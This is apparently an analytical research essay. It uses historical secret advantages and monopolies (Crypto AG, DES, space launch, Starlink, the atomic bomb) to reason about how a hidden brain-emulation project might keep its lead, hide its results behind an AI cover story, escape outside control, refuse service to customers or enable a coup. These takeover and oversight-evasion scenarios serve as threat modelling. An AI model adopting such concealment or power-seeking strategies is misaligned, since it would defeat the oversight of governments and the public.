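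Coppersmith wrote that IBM kept its reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened the American advantage over other countries. The unexplained S-boxes defended against the attack, though many outsiders had suspected that they concealed a trapdoor for the NSA.

However, the NSA wanted a shorter key. According to *Data Encryption Standard*, an encyclopedia article, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and settled for 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made it 256 times easier to try them all. This mainly helped attackers with a great deal of computing power, which in the 1970s meant the NSA more than anyone else. The agency thus accepted protection against a clever attack that others might discover, but weakened the cipher against the kind of attack it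 was best equipped to make.

The American lead in differential cryptanalysis lasted about 16 years. Other designers made ciphers without knowing about the technique, and some of those ciphers were very vulnerable to it. Bert den Boer broke the first version of the Japanese cipher FEAL in 1988 using a related idea, and Sean Murphy published an attack on a stronger version in 1990. The NSA could have read foreign ciphers with similar faults during those 16 years, but no public record shows whether it did.

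Outsiders still couldn't tell how much of the lead remained. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since then, and Coppersmith did not answer. The designers probably didn't know about another attack, linear cryptanalysis, because DES was less resistant to it. The Japanese researcher Mitsuru Matsui published that attack in 1993.

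### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold cipher machines to governments. Its founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, agreed over dinner in Washington in 1951 to sell his best models only to countries that the United States approved. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation based on internal CIA and West German histories, reports that the NSA designed the inner workings of some machines from 1967. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million.

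The firm made secure models for friendly governments and weakened ones for the rest. The weakened machines produced text that looked random but repeated itself often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. This could reduce months of codebreaking to seconds.

More than 120 countries bought from Crypto AG between the 1950s and the 2000s, and the files list at least 62 customers. At times in the 1980s, its machines accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The agency intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages during the Iran–Iraq War and could read 80–90 per cent of Iran's traffic. But the Soviet Union and China, which worried the firm's owners most, distrusted its Western connections and never bought from it.

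Keeping the secret from the firm's own engineers was difficult. In 1977 the chief executive dismissed Peter Frutiger, who had apparently repaired Syria's machines on his own initiative, making its messages unreadable to the agencies. A year later NSA officials worried that a new engineer, Mengia Caflisch, was "too bright to remain unwitting". She later designed a cipher so strong that the company had to drop it after making 50 machines, which it sold to banks. The agencies then recruited a respected mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, to supply flaws that were harder to spot and to discourage awkward questions. An emulation project could handle curious staff more easily, by restoring an emulated engineer to a state saved before she became suspicious.

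Customers grew suspicious too. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina believed that its machines were compromised, but Widman persuaded its officials that the fault lay in an older device, and they kept buying. In 1986 President Reagan described Libyan messages in such detail that he practically revealed the United States had read them. Iran, which knew that Libya used the same supplier, arrested the Crypto salesman Hans Bühler in 1992 and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the operation. At least six countries cancelled or suspended contracts during the publicity that followed, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

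Bühler's arrest ended the German partnership. BND officials had long objected to American insistence on selling weakened machines to allies, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. A reunified Germany also had more to lose in Europe if the operation was exposed. In 1993 Germany sold its share to the CIA for $17 million, and the Americans soon stopped giving it the intelligence. The CIA carried on alone until 2018. By then good encryption software was available to everyone, and the CIA sold what was left of the company.

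Miller's report led to an inquiry by the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services. The delegation did not doubt that the CIA history was authentic, though it found mistakes in its account of Switzerland. In *Fall Crypto AG* (GPDel, 2020), it concluded that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned the firm. The service did not expose the operation. It collected technical details so that it could read the weak ciphers itself, and later did so with American consent.

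Swiss police had looked into the firm more than once. In 1977 a former head of development told them about the weakened machines. The army's signals office took until 1983 to examine one and could neither prove nor rule out manipulation. In 1994 the police questioned Bühler and 20 other people but still couldn't identify the owners. The foreign intelligence service told them it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind the company.

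Within the service, only the head and one or two others knew about the operation. A later director refused to accept a briefing note about it in 2017, and no defence minister learned of it until 2019. The GPDel found that the cooperation was lawful but that keeping it from ministers was wrong. It also found that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did. Swissinfo noted that the countries under surveillance stayed particularly quiet, because complaining would have meant admitting their own carelessness.

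Miller also asks whether American officials knew that some customers were using the machines while planning assassinations or abusing their citizens, and kept silent to protect their source. The CIA and BND histories largely avoid this question.

### Export controls and the Clipper chip

In the 1990s the United States tried openly to keep its advantage in reading other people's messages. American law classed strong encryption as a weapon, and for much of the decade companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, 65,536 times fewer than a DES key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one such 40-bit key in eight days using idle workstations.

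The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones, in April 1993. Its cipher was strong, with an 80-bit key, but two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key and hand over the halves for authorised wiretaps. Each call began with a block of data that identified the chip to investigators. In 1994 Blaze showed that users could forge this block, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it and about one in 65,536 random attempts would pass. The chip was already unpopular by then. Few people outside the government bought it, and the administration had given it up by 1996.

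Both policies failed mainly because they came after the knowledge had spread. Anyone could read about RSA in a library. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that used RSA, and copies soon went abroad. The export rules covered the program but not books, so in 1995 MIT Press printed its code as a book, which volunteers overseas could scan back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to protect a lead that no longer existed, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

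Customers also knew that the Clipper chip would give a government access to their messages, because its designers announced it, whereas Crypto AG's machines gave such access secretly. In Britain, Pessimists Archive reports, GCHQ pressed before the 1997 election for a ban on public-key encryption unless it held everyone's private keys. GCHQ's own staff had invented public-key encryption first, but the agency could no longer contain it.

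The export rules kept encryption weak in much of the software that people used in the 1990s, which probably gave American intelligence several more years of easy access.

### What a hidden emulation project could expect

For each case, the table shows separately how long the advantage lasted and how long the public did not know of it. The Enigma figures count from 1940, when Britain began regularly reading German air force messages.

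| Secret | Advantage lasted | Secret lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Enigma | about 5 years, to 1945 | 34 years, to 1974 |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | nearly 7 years, to 1976 | 28 years, to 1997 |
| First working public-key cipher | about 3½ years, to 1977 | 24 years, to 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | about 16 years, to 1990 | about 20 years, to 1994 |
| Ownership of Crypto AG | 48 years, to 2018 | 50 years, to 2020 |

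All of these advantages lasted longer than the 20-month median lead in Bostrom's Cold War races. One reason is that rivals don't try to close a lead they don't know about. Stalin learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work, whereas Diffie and Hellman didn't know about Ellis's work. They found public-key cryptography because they wanted it for their own purposes and the necessary mathematics was public. A hidden emulation project would likewise face competition from anyone already trying to emulate a brain. But if it could stay hidden at all, its success would not persuade new rivals to start.

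A project that sold its emulations' work, or solved too many hard problems too quickly, would risk attracting attention, just as the British would have risked exposing their codebreaking by sinking every convoy it revealed. The project would have reason to use its emulations sparingly and to invent another explanation for their results. The British had to send a reconnaissance aircraft to provide a cover story, but an emulation project could simply credit an AI model.

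The need for secrecy would limit an emulation project less than it limited the codebreakers. Ultra was of little use until somebody acted on it, and the enemy might notice the action. Emulations could use the whole lead to improve their own software and study weapons inside one data centre, and outsiders would see only its demand for chips and electricity. The project's power might therefore grow just as fast, even though secrecy would slow its dealings with the outside world.

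A hidden project would also face little outside control. Courts, legislatures and foreign governments can't object to something they haven't heard of, and an agency that does find out may prefer to share in the benefits, as the Swiss intelligence service did. At Crypto AG, Frutiger could at least go to the police, and Bühler to the newspapers, but emulations running on a secret project's computers couldn't contact either without their owner's permission.

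## Space-launch monopolies and the power to refuse service

A country with a satellite but no rocket knows whom it depends on, unlike Crypto AG's customers, who did not know that they depended on a foreign government. The table gives dates for three periods in which one country or company could do something in space that others wanted to buy or copy.

| Holder | What it alone could do | Period | Length |
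|---|---|---|---|
| United States | launch Western communications satellites to geostationary orbit | April 1965 to December 1979 | 14 years 8 months |
| Russia | carry crews to the International Space Station | July 2011 to May 2020 | 8 years 10 months |
| SpaceX | land the booster of an orbital rocket upright, ready for reuse | December 2015 to November 2025 | almost 9 years 11 months |

A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, matches the Earth's rotation and so stays above the same spot. The American period runs from the launch of Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite, to the first flight of the European rocket Ariane. Ending it when Ariane first sent satellites towards geostationary orbit would add 18 months. SpaceX has never been the only company selling launches, so its row shows a lead in technology, not a monopoly over the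 service.

### The American terms for Symphonie

The United States used its control of launches partly to protect a second monopoly. In 1964 it and its allies set up Intelsat to run a single global satellite network. An American company, Comsat, managed Intelsat and at first held 61 per cent of it. In 1965 the White House told government agencies not to give other countries help that would significantly advance their own communications satellites.

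France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build two such satellites, called Symphonie. They hoped to catch up with American industry and win more of Intelsat's contracts, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970). The project's cost rose from a planned $40 million to almost $130 million in three years. The engineers had to keep each satellite under 400 pounds so that Europa II, a rocket several European countries were developing together, could lift it. To save weight, they gave up one of three transmitting antennas.

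In 1968 the Symphonie project's directors asked NASA whether it would launch the satellites instead. NASA said it would, for a fee, if both sides agreed that Symphonie was experimental. The directors took this to mean that the United States would not launch a European satellite that earned money. American officials had some reason for caution, since the CIA noted that French officials had privately described Symphonie as the start of a working system.

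The United States wanted Europe to stop developing rockets and spend the money on the American programme that became the Space Shuttle. In October 1970, Under Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson offered launches in return. The United States would launch a European communications satellite unless two thirds of Intelsat's members voted against it. Intelsat had 77 members, so the launch would go ahead even if 51 objected.

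After Comsat complained, the United States reversed the rule early in 1971, so that two thirds had to vote in favour. A European satellite now needed 52 supporters. Johnson assured Comsat's president in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* that a satellite the United States opposed as harmful to Intelsat had only the remotest chance of getting that many.

Some American officials thought this went too far. In the NASA memorandum *Items of Interest* (August 1971), the agency's deputy head recorded that two White House advisers called a later version of the terms a "blatant U.S. veto". The advisers wanted to sell Europe rockets that it could launch from its own soil for any peaceful purpose.

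The written policy, which Johnson sent to the Europeans in September 1971, was more generous. The United States would launch any communications satellite that Intelsat recommended, and expected to launch any that it had supported within Intelsat. It would decide other cases individually. Europeans would pay the same as private American customers, and their payloads would wait no longer than American ones. They could also buy rockets to launch from their own sites, and no longer had to join the Shuttle programme. In October 1972 the White House's *Launch Assurance Policy* extended these assurances to every country whose satellite was peaceful and complied with international agreements.

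Symphonie's directors had little choice by then. Europa II failed on its first flight in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in 1973. The Soviet Union said it could not launch the satellites before 1976. In June 1974 France and West Germany accepted the American terms, and the United States launched the two satellites from Cape Canaveral that December and the following August. Badenoch explains in *The unfinished Symphonie* that the contract allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but no commercial ones.

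### How far the terms led to Ariane

People involved with Ariane have often credited the United States for the programme's existence. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, an account by the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, traces the programme to an American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". Hubert Curien, who headed the French space agency, says in Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* that Symphonie helped bring about the decision to build Ariane. André Lebeau, another former head of the agency, went further, thinking that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without conditions.

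The restrictive contract that France and West Germany signed cannot have led to Ariane, because European ministers had approved the rocket almost 11 months earlier, on 31 July 1973. Only the earlier American answers, from 1968 onwards, could have influenced them, and formal American policy had become more liberal in the meantime. Europe had also been trying to build a satellite launcher since the early 1960s, before any quarrel over Symphonie.

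France wanted its own access to space whatever the Americans offered, but it needed partners to share the cost, and Britain in particular preferred to buy cheaper American launches. ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane* describes the bargain. France would pay most of the cost and cover any overruns, and it asked the others for 40 per cent. In return, West Germany got a laboratory to fly in the Shuttle, and Britain got a satellite for ships. The ministers negotiated all night and voted at dawn. The decision was so close that American unreliability may well have determined the outcome, as Lebeau believed, but that unreliability would have had little effect without French money.

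Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, six years and five months after the vote. Its founders created a company, Arianespace, to sell the launches. One of them recalls in Via Satellite (2026) that an early order from Intelsat made the idea of the company more credible. The American terms had protected Intelsat, but they had also encouraged the development of Ariane, and Intelsat became one of Arianespace's first customers. By 2003 Ariane 4, a later model, had won half the market for launching commercial satellites, according to ESA's *The Ariane launcher family* (2003). It also benefited from President Reagan's decision to take most commercial satellites off the Shuttle after the *Challenger* disaster of 1986.

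The United States had not used its launch monopoly more harshly because it had obligations to the other members of Intelsat, it wanted good relations with its allies, and some officials hoped that civilian rockets would distract France from developing missiles. Many also expected the Shuttle to make European rockets obsolete, so they saw little need to prevent Ariane.

### Russia and the price of a seat

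When the last Shuttle landed in July 2011, Russia's three-seat Soyuz became the only way to reach the space station. The table shows what NASA agreed to pay for a return trip. The first and sixth rows come from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), and the others from NASA's contract announcements.

| Agreement | Seats | Price per seat |
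|---|---|---|
| Cheapest seat from 2006 onwards | – | $21.3 million |
| April 2010 | 6 | $55.8 million |
| March 2011 | 12 | $62.7 million |
| April 2013 | 6 | $70.7 million |
| August 2015 | 6 | $81.7 million |
| 2017, resold by Boeing | 5 | $74.7 million |
| May 2020 | 1 | $90.3 million |

About 60 per cent of the price rise came before Russia had its monopoly. The United States had announced in 2004 that it would retire the Shuttle, so Russian negotiators knew for years that NASA would soon have no alternative. Between the agreements of March 2011 and May 2020, the price rose by another 44 per cent, much faster than American inflation.

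Even so, Russia charged far less than NASA could have paid to avoid abandoning a station that cost it $3–4 billion a year. The inspector general later estimated that a seat on the American replacements would cost about $55 million on SpaceX's Crew Dragon and about $90 million on Boeing's Starliner, according to *Here's How Much NASA Is Paying Per Seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon*. The highest Soyuz price was therefore about the same as Starliner's.

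Relations broke down in 2014, when the United States imposed sanctions over Russia's annexation of Crimea. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister, suggested that the Americans use a trampoline to get their astronauts to the International Space Station. Russia still flew every astronaut it had agreed to carry, because it needed the income and ran the station jointly with the United States. The American segment supplied electricity to the Russian segment, whose engines kept the station in orbit.

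NASA was already paying for alternatives to Soyuz. By August 2019 it had awarded $8.5 billion for commercial crew transport, more than twice the $3.9 billion it spent on 70 Soyuz seats, though some of this was for flights rather than development. Lower fares alone would have taken a long time to justify that sum. NASA was also paying to end its reliance on Soyuz, which it had hoped to do by 2015. Congress slowed this by giving the programme less than NASA requested in its first three years.

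NASA even paid extra to avoid depending on a single American company. Its Office of Inspector General found that NASA gave Boeing $287.2 million more than its fixed prices, partly to keep it in the programme as a second supplier, and judged $187 million of that unnecessary. Boeing did not fly its first crewed test until 2024, and technical faults led NASA to bring the two astronauts home on a SpaceX Dragon.

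By 2019 American law was an obstacle too, because a non-proliferation act barred payments to Russia for Soyuz seats without a waiver, and the waiver was running out. Each Soyuz also took three years to build. NASA expected to have only one astronaut on its side of the station in 2020, who would have little time for research. SpaceX ended the Russian monopoly in May 2020 by launching two astronauts.

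### OneWeb in 2022

Russia treated a commercial customer differently after invading Ukraine in February 2022. OneWeb, a satellite internet company based in London and partly owned by the British government, had 36 satellites on a Soyuz rocket in Kazakhstan. Two days before the planned launch, the Russian space agency Roscosmos, which Rogozin now headed, demanded a guarantee that nobody would use the satellites for military purposes and told the British government to sell its shares.

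Britain refused. OneWeb's board voted to suspend all its launches from the site, and Roscosmos took the rocket off the pad and kept the satellites. Most accounts describe this as a Russian cancellation, although OneWeb had also chosen to stop. OneWeb later recorded a $229 million loss on the affair, including prepaid launches and insurance.

Within three weeks OneWeb had a contract with SpaceX, whose Starlink network was its main competitor, and it soon signed another with India's space agency. An Indian rocket launched its next batch in October, less than eight months after the Russian demand. By March 2023 OneWeb had enough satellites for global coverage. The refusal hurt OneWeb but did not stop it, because it could buy launches elsewhere. Russia lost most of its Western launch business.

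Roscosmos still carried NASA's astronauts. Russian state media circulated a video suggesting that cosmonauts might leave the American Mark Vande Hei behind, but he came home on a Soyuz in March 2022 as planned. That July the two agencies agreed to exchange seats so that each could reach the space station if the other's spacecraft failed. Russia needed only money from OneWeb, but it depended on NASA in orbit.

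### SpaceX's dominance in launch

SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets in 2025, about 85 per cent of American orbital launches and nearly twice China's total, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026). That was about half of orbital launches worldwide. SpaceX's share of the mass sent to orbit that year was larger, at 81 per cent, or 2,330 tonnes, according to Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026).

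The Russian technology site ixbt.com (2026) put SpaceX's share of the mass launched in 2026 at about 80 per cent as of mid-October, while International Business Times' *5 Biggest Competitors Challenging SpaceX's Dominance of the Space Industry in 2026* (2026) put it at roughly 87 per cent. Kadoa counted 1,683 tonnes launched by SpaceX up to 14 November. At that rate, SpaceX would launch about 1,930 tonnes in 2026, 17 per cent less than in 2025.

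These shares exaggerate SpaceX's power over customers, because roughly three quarters of its flights in 2025 carried satellites for its own Starlink network. But outside customers with medium-sized or heavy satellites still have few alternatives. Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*, a study for the consultancy Analysys Mason, conclude that customers are becoming more dependent on SpaceX and that competing with it is getting harder.

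SpaceX's prospectus claims "at least a 10-year lead" from its first booster landing in December 2015. That is a slight overstatement if the lead ended when Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, landed the booster of its New Glenn rocket in November 2025. But landing one booster did not make Blue Origin an equal competitor. SpaceX took 15 months after its first landing to fly a used booster, and by 2025 it was landing several a week. An explosion on the launch pad grounded New Glenn in May 2026.

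The lead lasted far longer than the Cold War leads Bostrom describes, partly because few rivals tried hard to catch up. European governments approved Ariane 6 in 2014 as a single-use rocket, and many experts doubted that reuse would save money. Ariane 6 was four years late, and Soyuz was no longer available either. Europe had built Ariane to avoid relying on foreign rockets, but it had to buy Falcon 9 launches for a space telescope and for satellites of Galileo, its navigation system.

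SpaceX has generally sold launches to its rivals. Besides OneWeb, it has launched satellites for Amazon, which is building a competing internet network, and cargo spacecraft for Northrop Grumman, which competes with it to supply the space station. Amazon first chose other companies' rockets and turned to SpaceX in 2023, when those rockets were late and a shareholder had sued Amazon's board for ignoring SpaceX. Smaller rocket companies have complained more about SpaceX's prices than about refusals. They say it carries small satellites so cheaply that new entrants struggle to survive.

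SpaceX has good commercial reasons to serve competitors. Launching Amazon's satellites brings in money that would otherwise go to another rocket company. Refusing would risk an antitrust case and give Amazon, which can afford its own rockets, more reason to support Blue Origin.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Dominance in satellite internet gives a company a different kind of power from dominance in launch. A launch company deals with a customer for a few months or years and can't take back a satellite once it is in orbit. An internet provider serves its customers continuously and can cut off a region within minutes. SpaceX had about 9,600 Starlink satellites in March 2026, which it could afford mainly because its own rockets launched them at cost. Most customers on land can still use cables, mobile networks or other satellites. According to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look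 Into Company’s Financials* (2026), Starlink's average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $99 in 2023 to $66 in early 2026, so SpaceX does not seem to be using its position to overcharge subscribers.

An army in the field has fewer alternatives. SpaceX switched on Starlink for Ukraine within hours of a public request in February 2022, and Ukrainian troops came to depend on it to communicate and control drones.

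The best-known dispute concerns a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, that September. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, claimed that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast, so that explosive drone boats lost contact and washed ashore. Isaacson soon corrected this. Coverage there had never been active, the Ukrainians had wrongly believed it was, and Musk had refused their urgent request to turn it on. Musk said he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and also pointed to American sanctions on Crimea. Refusing to extend a service is less drastic than cutting it off during an attack, but the drones failed in both accounts.

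In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink service in late September 2022, and that this disconnected Ukrainian units near Kherson and in the Donetsk region during a counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong.

Payment caused another argument. In October 2022 Musk said that SpaceX could not fund Ukraine's service indefinitely, but the next day he said it would keep doing so. The Pentagon signed a contract for the service in 2023, and Poland paid for many of the terminals. Contracts like these limit what SpaceX can do by itself, but they also give the governments that pay a say in the service. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off if it rejected a deal on its minerals. Musk called the report false.

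In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off. The Polish foreign minister replied that Poland would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable, and later that day Musk said he would never turn Starlink off or use it as a bargaining chip. Shares in Eutelsat, the French company that now owns OneWeb, more than tripled in a few days that month, and in June the French government led a €1.35 billion investment in it. SpaceX had not cut off any European customer, but the possibility that it might was enough to bring money to a much smaller rival.

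### The threat to withdraw Dragon

In June 2025 President Trump quarrelled with Musk and suggested cancelling his companies' government contracts to save money. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon "immediately". Since Starliner was not in service, this would have left NASA dependent on Soyuz again and the station without its main American cargo ship.

Some early headlines reported that SpaceX had decided to withdraw Dragon. SpaceX never began the withdrawal, and within hours Musk told a stranger who had advised him to calm down that the company would not decommission the spacecraft. A Dragon took a private crew to the station later that month, and NASA's next crew followed in August.

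Both sides would have suffered if they had carried out their threats. SpaceX had signed contracts for future flights, and breaking them would have endangered much of its other government business, including military launches and Starshield, a version of Starlink for government and military use. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) describes Starshield as a route to further growth. The president can also legally require companies to prioritise defence orders. But the government couldn't easily cancel SpaceX's contracts, because only SpaceX could do much of the work. American newspapers reported that officials reviewed the contracts and found most of them essential, and that NASA and the Pentagon urged other companies to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster.

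The episode also showed how much could depend on one person's temper. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a later version of its prospectus, says that Musk's shares let him elect the whole board. Directors of an ordinary public company might have stopped him from threatening the company's largest customer.

### What an emulation firm could refuse

A sole emulation project that rented out labour would have more control over its customers than a launch company has. It would probably keep its emulations on its own computers, since a customer that held the emulation files could copy them. The project could then stop work as quickly as SpaceX can switch off Starlink. The customer would also lose whatever the emulations had learned about its business. If a rented engineer had spent a year designing a power station, a replacement would have to start by reading the design documents.

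The project could also attach conditions, most obviously by forbidding customers to use its workers for brain emulation research, much as the United States barred Symphonie from competing commercially. But customers bound by this rule would know that the project meant to keep them dependent.

Whether the customer then built its own emulations would depend on how likely it thought a refusal was. Suppose that building them costs *K* and saves *m* a year in charges, that a refusal would do harm *H*, and that the customer expects one with probability *r* a year. Over *T* years, building is worthwhile if *T*(*m* + *rH*) exceeds *K*. For example, a government might be able to build its own for $30 billion, within Schons's guess of tens of billions, and save $1 billion a year. If a refusal would cost it $100 billion, then over ten years it should build if it thinks the chance of refusal is above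 2 per cent a year. One angry message from the project's owner could easily raise its estimate from 1 per cent to 5, which would be enough to justify building.

Reliability matters more than price in this calculation, which fits the history of space launch. NASA tolerated rising Soyuz fares for years but spent billions to stop depending on them, and Europe developed Ariane although American rockets were cheaper. An emulation project that kept its prices moderate and never threatened anyone might therefore keep its monopoly longer than one that earned more from it. The launch monopolies lasted about nine to fifteen years, partly because most customers could get what they needed without building it themselves.

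A refusal would do the most damage before any alternative existed. OneWeb resumed launches in less than eight months because it could buy another rocket, whereas Europe had to wait more than six years for Ariane. An emulation project's customers could use human workers and AI for many jobs, but for work that only emulations could do, they would have to wait for a rival project to succeed, which might take 7–20 months even with superhuman AI. A customer that understood this would start building an alternative before it was refused service.

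## Why monopolists held back, and which reasons would bind an emulation project

SpaceX and Russia mostly kept serving their customers because they needed the money. The United States had other reasons for not attacking the Soviet Union, and British codebreakers had yet others for leaving some targets alone.

| Monopoly and holder | Length of lead | Main use | Main restraint | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
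| Atomic bomb, United States | 4 years 1 month | bombing Japan, then deterring the Soviet Union | few bombs at first, later the Soviet army in Europe | a Soviet bomb, helped by spies |
| Reading Enigma, Britain | about 5 years | finding German forces | fear of revealing the source | Germany's defeat |
| Public-key cryptography, Britain | 3½ to 7 years | almost none | none, since GCHQ saw little value in it | independent discovery |
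| Differential cryptanalysis, United States | about 16 years | strengthening DES | fear of revealing the method | independent discovery |
| Crypto AG, United States and West Germany | 48 years | reading customers' messages | fear of revealing the source | good encryption software for everyone |
| Western satellite launches, United States | 14 years 8 months | protecting Intelsat | obligations to allies | Ariane |
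| Crew flights to the space station, Russia | 8 years 10 months | raising the fare | need for NASA's money and electricity | SpaceX's Crew Dragon |
| Reusable boosters, SpaceX | almost 9 years 11 months | cheap launches, above all for Starlink | need for customers | Blue Origin's first landing |

In most of these cases the holder held back because somebody else could harm it in return. The United States faced a Soviet army that could have taken Western Europe, and Russia relied on American electricity for its part of the space station. The atomic case is the only one in which conscience clearly mattered, and Soviet strength was a reason for caution there too. An emulation project's behaviour would therefore depend heavily on who could still harm it.

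### Bostrom's explanation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the United States may have had, or could have gained, a decisive military advantage during its atomic monopoly and for some time afterwards. He describes two ways to turn that advantage into a singleton. The United States could have built as many bombs as possible and threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme. Or it could have traded its monopoly for a strong world government, in the form of a United Nations that had no vetoes and held the only nuclear weapons. He treats the Baruch Plan as a version of the second.

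He thinks nobody tried to conquer the world by nuclear war in large part because the moral, economic, political and human toll would have been almost unthinkable. A negotiated singleton, by contrast, might have required fairly little sacrifice.

Conquest might also have failed. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dropped its first few bombs on Soviet cities and built more before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. The small American stockpile of those years supports the second argument.

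Bostrom also gives reasons why people might turn down such a chance even if it required only an acceptable sacrifice. Most people and governments value each extra gain less than the one before. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much, even though it would lose nothing on average. If ten times the territory is worth only about three times as much to the state (the square root of ten), it would want at least a 32 per cent chance of winning.

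Many people also don't try to maximise anything. They stop when they have enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the result, or behave as they think a president or a general should. They know that revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, which makes irreversible and unprecedented acts less attractive.

Conspirators also have to worry about each other. If 60 people out of a group of 100 seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 could later do the same to the other 25, and 20 of the 35 could then exclude the other 15. Each of the original 100 therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules alone.

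Bostrom thinks an AI might have none of these inhibitions. It might value its thousandth gain as much as its first, have no scruples and foresee the consequences better than people can. If it were a single agent, it would have no fellow conspirators to fear.

### Would emulations share human caution?

An emulation would start with the caution and scruples of the person it was copied from. A human-level emulation would also be no better than a person at predicting the result of a coup, though it might have more time to think about it.

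However, a project bent on conquest could choose people who care about a cause far more than their own safety and don't lose interest once they have partly succeeded. The average person's caution would then be irrelevant.

Copying would not automatically solve the conspirators' problem. A hundred copies of a person who wants to rule could become rivals, since each may want to rule, while copies of a person who wants her religion to triumph would all want the same thing. Bostrom makes this point about superorganisms, which he thinks depend on a shared goal rather than on descent from one person. In his view, making one requires partially solving the control problem, his term for the difficulty of getting an artificial mind to do what its makers intend.

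Shulman suggests how even a selfish person's copies might come to cooperate. Suppose a woman is about to become two emulations and cares equally about both. She will do best by her own standards if each cares about the other as much as about itself, so she has a reason to accept training that would make them care this way.

Emulations might therefore have human-like judgement but be as disciplined as a unified AI, in which case a badly mistaken leader would have fewer colleagues willing to stop her.

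### Capacity and retaliation

A shortage of bombs and crews explains much of American restraint in 1947. A shortage of computers would similarly limit an emulation project, whoever owned it. If each emulation needed 20,000 H100-equivalents, the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 could have run only about 750 of them. A government might overcome the shortage sooner than a company, since it can requisition data centres.

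Better hardware would weaken this restraint. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a forecast that the largest AI company will have about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030. It calculates that the company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers if AI became as efficient as the brain. The same chips would run only about 5,000 emulations.

Five thousand emulations could not occupy a foreign country, but they might be enough for a coup at home. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. But emulations have no bodies, so they would need robots or human soldiers.

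The threat of retaliation should deter a state with the only emulations more than it deterred the United States in the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union could not hit American cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build superintelligent AI, holds that such AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear powers' ability to threaten retaliation. A technology that spread gradually through the economy, as in the Industrial Revolution, might give its leading country no such advantage. Emulated labour would probably be closer to this at first, because factories would still have to build any missile defences the emulations designed.

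Foreign governments may not distinguish between a company and its home country, so they might retaliate against the country's cities for what the company does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Rivals might also strike early. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that they would do so against an AI project that sought a strategic monopoly.

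Backup copies would weaken the threat of retaliation only if emulations, and not human owners, were in charge.

### People a ruler cannot do without

Davidson and colleagues point out that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. In 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line complied. A ruler with emulations would need to find only one official who would obey, because he could fill every other post with copies of that person.

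The need for many people's cooperation is probably the most important restraint that emulation could remove. KatjaGrace commented in her reading group that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, a small group of Americans would have found it hard to do so. They would have needed bomber crews, factory workers and Congress to cooperate. Emulations could replace analysts, planners and many officials quite early, but could replace soldiers and factory workers only once there were enough robots.

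A government could go further with this than a company, because it already commands an army and can decide who works in its ministries. A company would still depend on human suppliers, power stations and police forces that take orders from somebody else. The company's best chance of escaping that dependence would be to supply the government with staff.

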